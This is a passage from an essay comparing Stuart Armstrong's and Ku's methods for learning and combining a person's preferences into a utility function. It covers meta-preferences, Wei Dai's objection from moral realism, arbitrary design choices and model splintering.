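Armstrong lets a person's views about her own preferences change the weights of those preferences. For example, a woman might love music but have grown up in a sect that considers it sinful. If her love of music has a weight of 0.8 and her wish to be rid of that love has a weight of 0.3, the wish reduces the weight of the love to 0.5, so she still has good reason to go to concerts. If the wish were stronger than the love, the love's weight would fall to zero but no further, because wanting to stop loving music isn't the same as wanting to avoid it.

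Under Ku's procedure, her love of music could disappear from the result, however strong it is now. This could happen if her wish reflects a standard she uses to decide what to value and her other standards don't overrule it. Ku says that first-order views don't matter much unless the person's own standards support them. For Ku, then, a value is mistaken if it fails those standards. Armstrong, who has no single test of error, removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, ignores those that only manipulation would produce, and otherwise lets stronger preferences outweigh weaker ones.

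Neither procedure would correct Caligula's cruelty if his values were coherent. Armstrong says that if someone is evil, the utility function should reflect that, and Ku's procedure would keep the cruelty if Caligula's standards approved of it.

A person's views about her preferences can also be uninformed. *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) describes two robots sorting blue eggs and red cubes into bins. Before they start, one robot doesn't care which of them does the sorting. Halfway through, it wants to have done at least as much as the other. Suppose that before starting, it also wants its utility function to follow its later judgements, but wrongly expects to remain indifferent. Armstrong follows the robot's wish and corrects its prediction, so the utility function includes its later desire to keep up.

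This is an easy case, because the robot is ignorant only about a future fact. A man who has heard few arguments but is confident that none could improve his values is a harder case. Armstrong says he would give more weight to the man's ordinary preferences than to the man's views about those preferences. That may well give a better result, but the weighting would rest on Armstrong's judgement rather than the man's.

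Views about preferences can conflict too. Suppose a woman thinks with strength 1 that she should ignore her principles and trust her feelings, and with strength 0.6 that she should do the opposite. Armstrong's 2018 version applies these views in both orders and averages the results. If the view favoring feelings comes first, it keeps its weight of 1 and reduces the other to zero. If the view favoring principles comes first, it keeps its weight of 0.6 and reduces the other to 0.4. On average, feelings get 0.7 and principles get 0.3. Ku would instead look at how the conflict turned out in the woman's possible futures, and give more influence to the futures that best satisfied her standards.

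In his later agenda, Armstrong avoids circularity by sorting views about preferences into levels. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the method as combining the preferences at the top level first and then using the result to combine those below. This doesn't help with a view that applies to itself, such as the view that all simple views about preferences should count for less. Many people would also reject any account of their values just because a machine had produced it. Armstrong suggests involving them in the process, but he hasn't solved this problem either.

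### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who drew up the list of six views about how far values converge, objects that Armstrong's method assumes realism is false. Suppose there is a truth about value, namely that the best future contains as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. If people now care only a little about this aim, the method would devote only a small part of the universe's resources to it, which would be a terrible outcome on that theory of value.

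Wei Dai also thinks many people have bad ideas about how to form their values. Applying the method to a philosopher such as William MacAskill would be less worrying, but MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. To follow his wishes, the AI would have to learn how to do philosophy, and Wei Dai doesn't think anyone knows how to teach an AI to do that. Wei Dai would therefore like to understand philosophical method before anyone fixes the values of a powerful AI, and hopes people might come to agree on how to do philosophy, as they mostly do on how to do mathematics. If that takes too long, AI developers around the world would need to coordinate so that competition doesn't push them into fixing values early.

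Armstrong replies that he is looking for an adequate result and doesn't think there is a uniquely right one. A result is adequate if it isn't disastrous by the person's current values, and if each of her strong values has a strong influence on it unless her other values oppose it. He would defer to anyone who gave compelling reasons for a particular theory of ethics, but the longer he works on these questions, the less coherent he finds realism. He is willing to add some realist assumptions because he expects this would only replace one adequate result with another.

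This doesn't fully answer Wei Dai, because Armstrong judges adequacy by what people value now. If realism is true, people could be content with a terrible future. Armstrong adds that if there were strong evidence for some forms of realism, he could build them into the method, or tell people about them and let their preferences change. But that helps only if the evidence is found before the AI starts acting on a fixed utility function.

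But Armstrong expects people's values to become fixed soon even if we wait, as people gain the ability to modify themselves, and he would rather choose a stable utility function than let people drift into one. Whether he is right matters at least as much as whether realism is true. Another participant pointed out that under Wei Dai's approach, people must also eventually hand over control to some method of reflection. They might understand philosophy better by then, but they would still have to decide when they understood it well enough.

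Ku's procedure leaves more room for philosophy, because a person's standards may require her to keep looking for a truth about value. But a reader asked Ku what would happen if people wanted to freeze their moral views because of the status games they were playing. Ku replied that the procedure avoids distortions such as status games. That answer covers people who want to stop thinking only out of a desire for status, but not people whose standards for deciding what to value include loyalty to their present views.

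### Choices that the person does not make

Armstrong calls some of his choices arbitrary. He starts with two ways of combining preferences, though he could have used one or ten, and he has to decide how strong a person's views about the method must be to change it much. He compares himself to someone who gives an AI a rough design for a racing car, with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and expects it to change almost everything else.

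These choices are arbitrary in that no reason favours exactly these, but people can still criticise them. In the sorting example, the robot has no view about whether a blue egg is better off on the conveyor belt or on the floor. Armstrong fills this gap by giving the two groups of positions the same average score. As a result, some positions on the belt get a positive score, although the robot thinks every step along the belt is bad. The robot's wish that only the bins should matter happens to remove the error, but a person might have no such wish.

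Ku has to make several arbitrary choices, but doesn't describe them as arbitrary. An algorithm that summarises the brain more briefly may represent the person as less rational, so Ku must decide how to weigh brevity against rationality. Ku also has to choose a language in which to measure brevity, a rule for combining the utility functions of future selves, and a way to balance likelihood against agential identity. In the altruist's case, a lower score for drifting with her friends would have made her future depend more on her own reflection. She can't use her own standards to choose that score, because Ku needs the score to work out what following those standards would lead to.

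Both also choose to end with a utility function. Armstrong does so because utility functions are stable and easy to apply in new situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reply that a utility function leaves out values a person can't compare. The robot's egg shows what can happen when someone fills in a missing comparison.

New situations cause trouble even for someone whose values are complete. If a purple cube comes along the belt, the robot could ignore it, treat it as partly a red cube, or put it in a new bin between the other two. All three options fit everything the robot wanted before. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong calls this problem model splintering, which happens when the concepts behind a goal break down. He compares it to physicists giving up the ether, the substance thought to carry light, and having to find a new framework and extend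 their old results to it. The physicists could test their new framework by experiment, but for the purple cube Armstrong can only appeal to how the robot's concepts generalise, to its views about its own preferences, or to a default that somebody else has picked.
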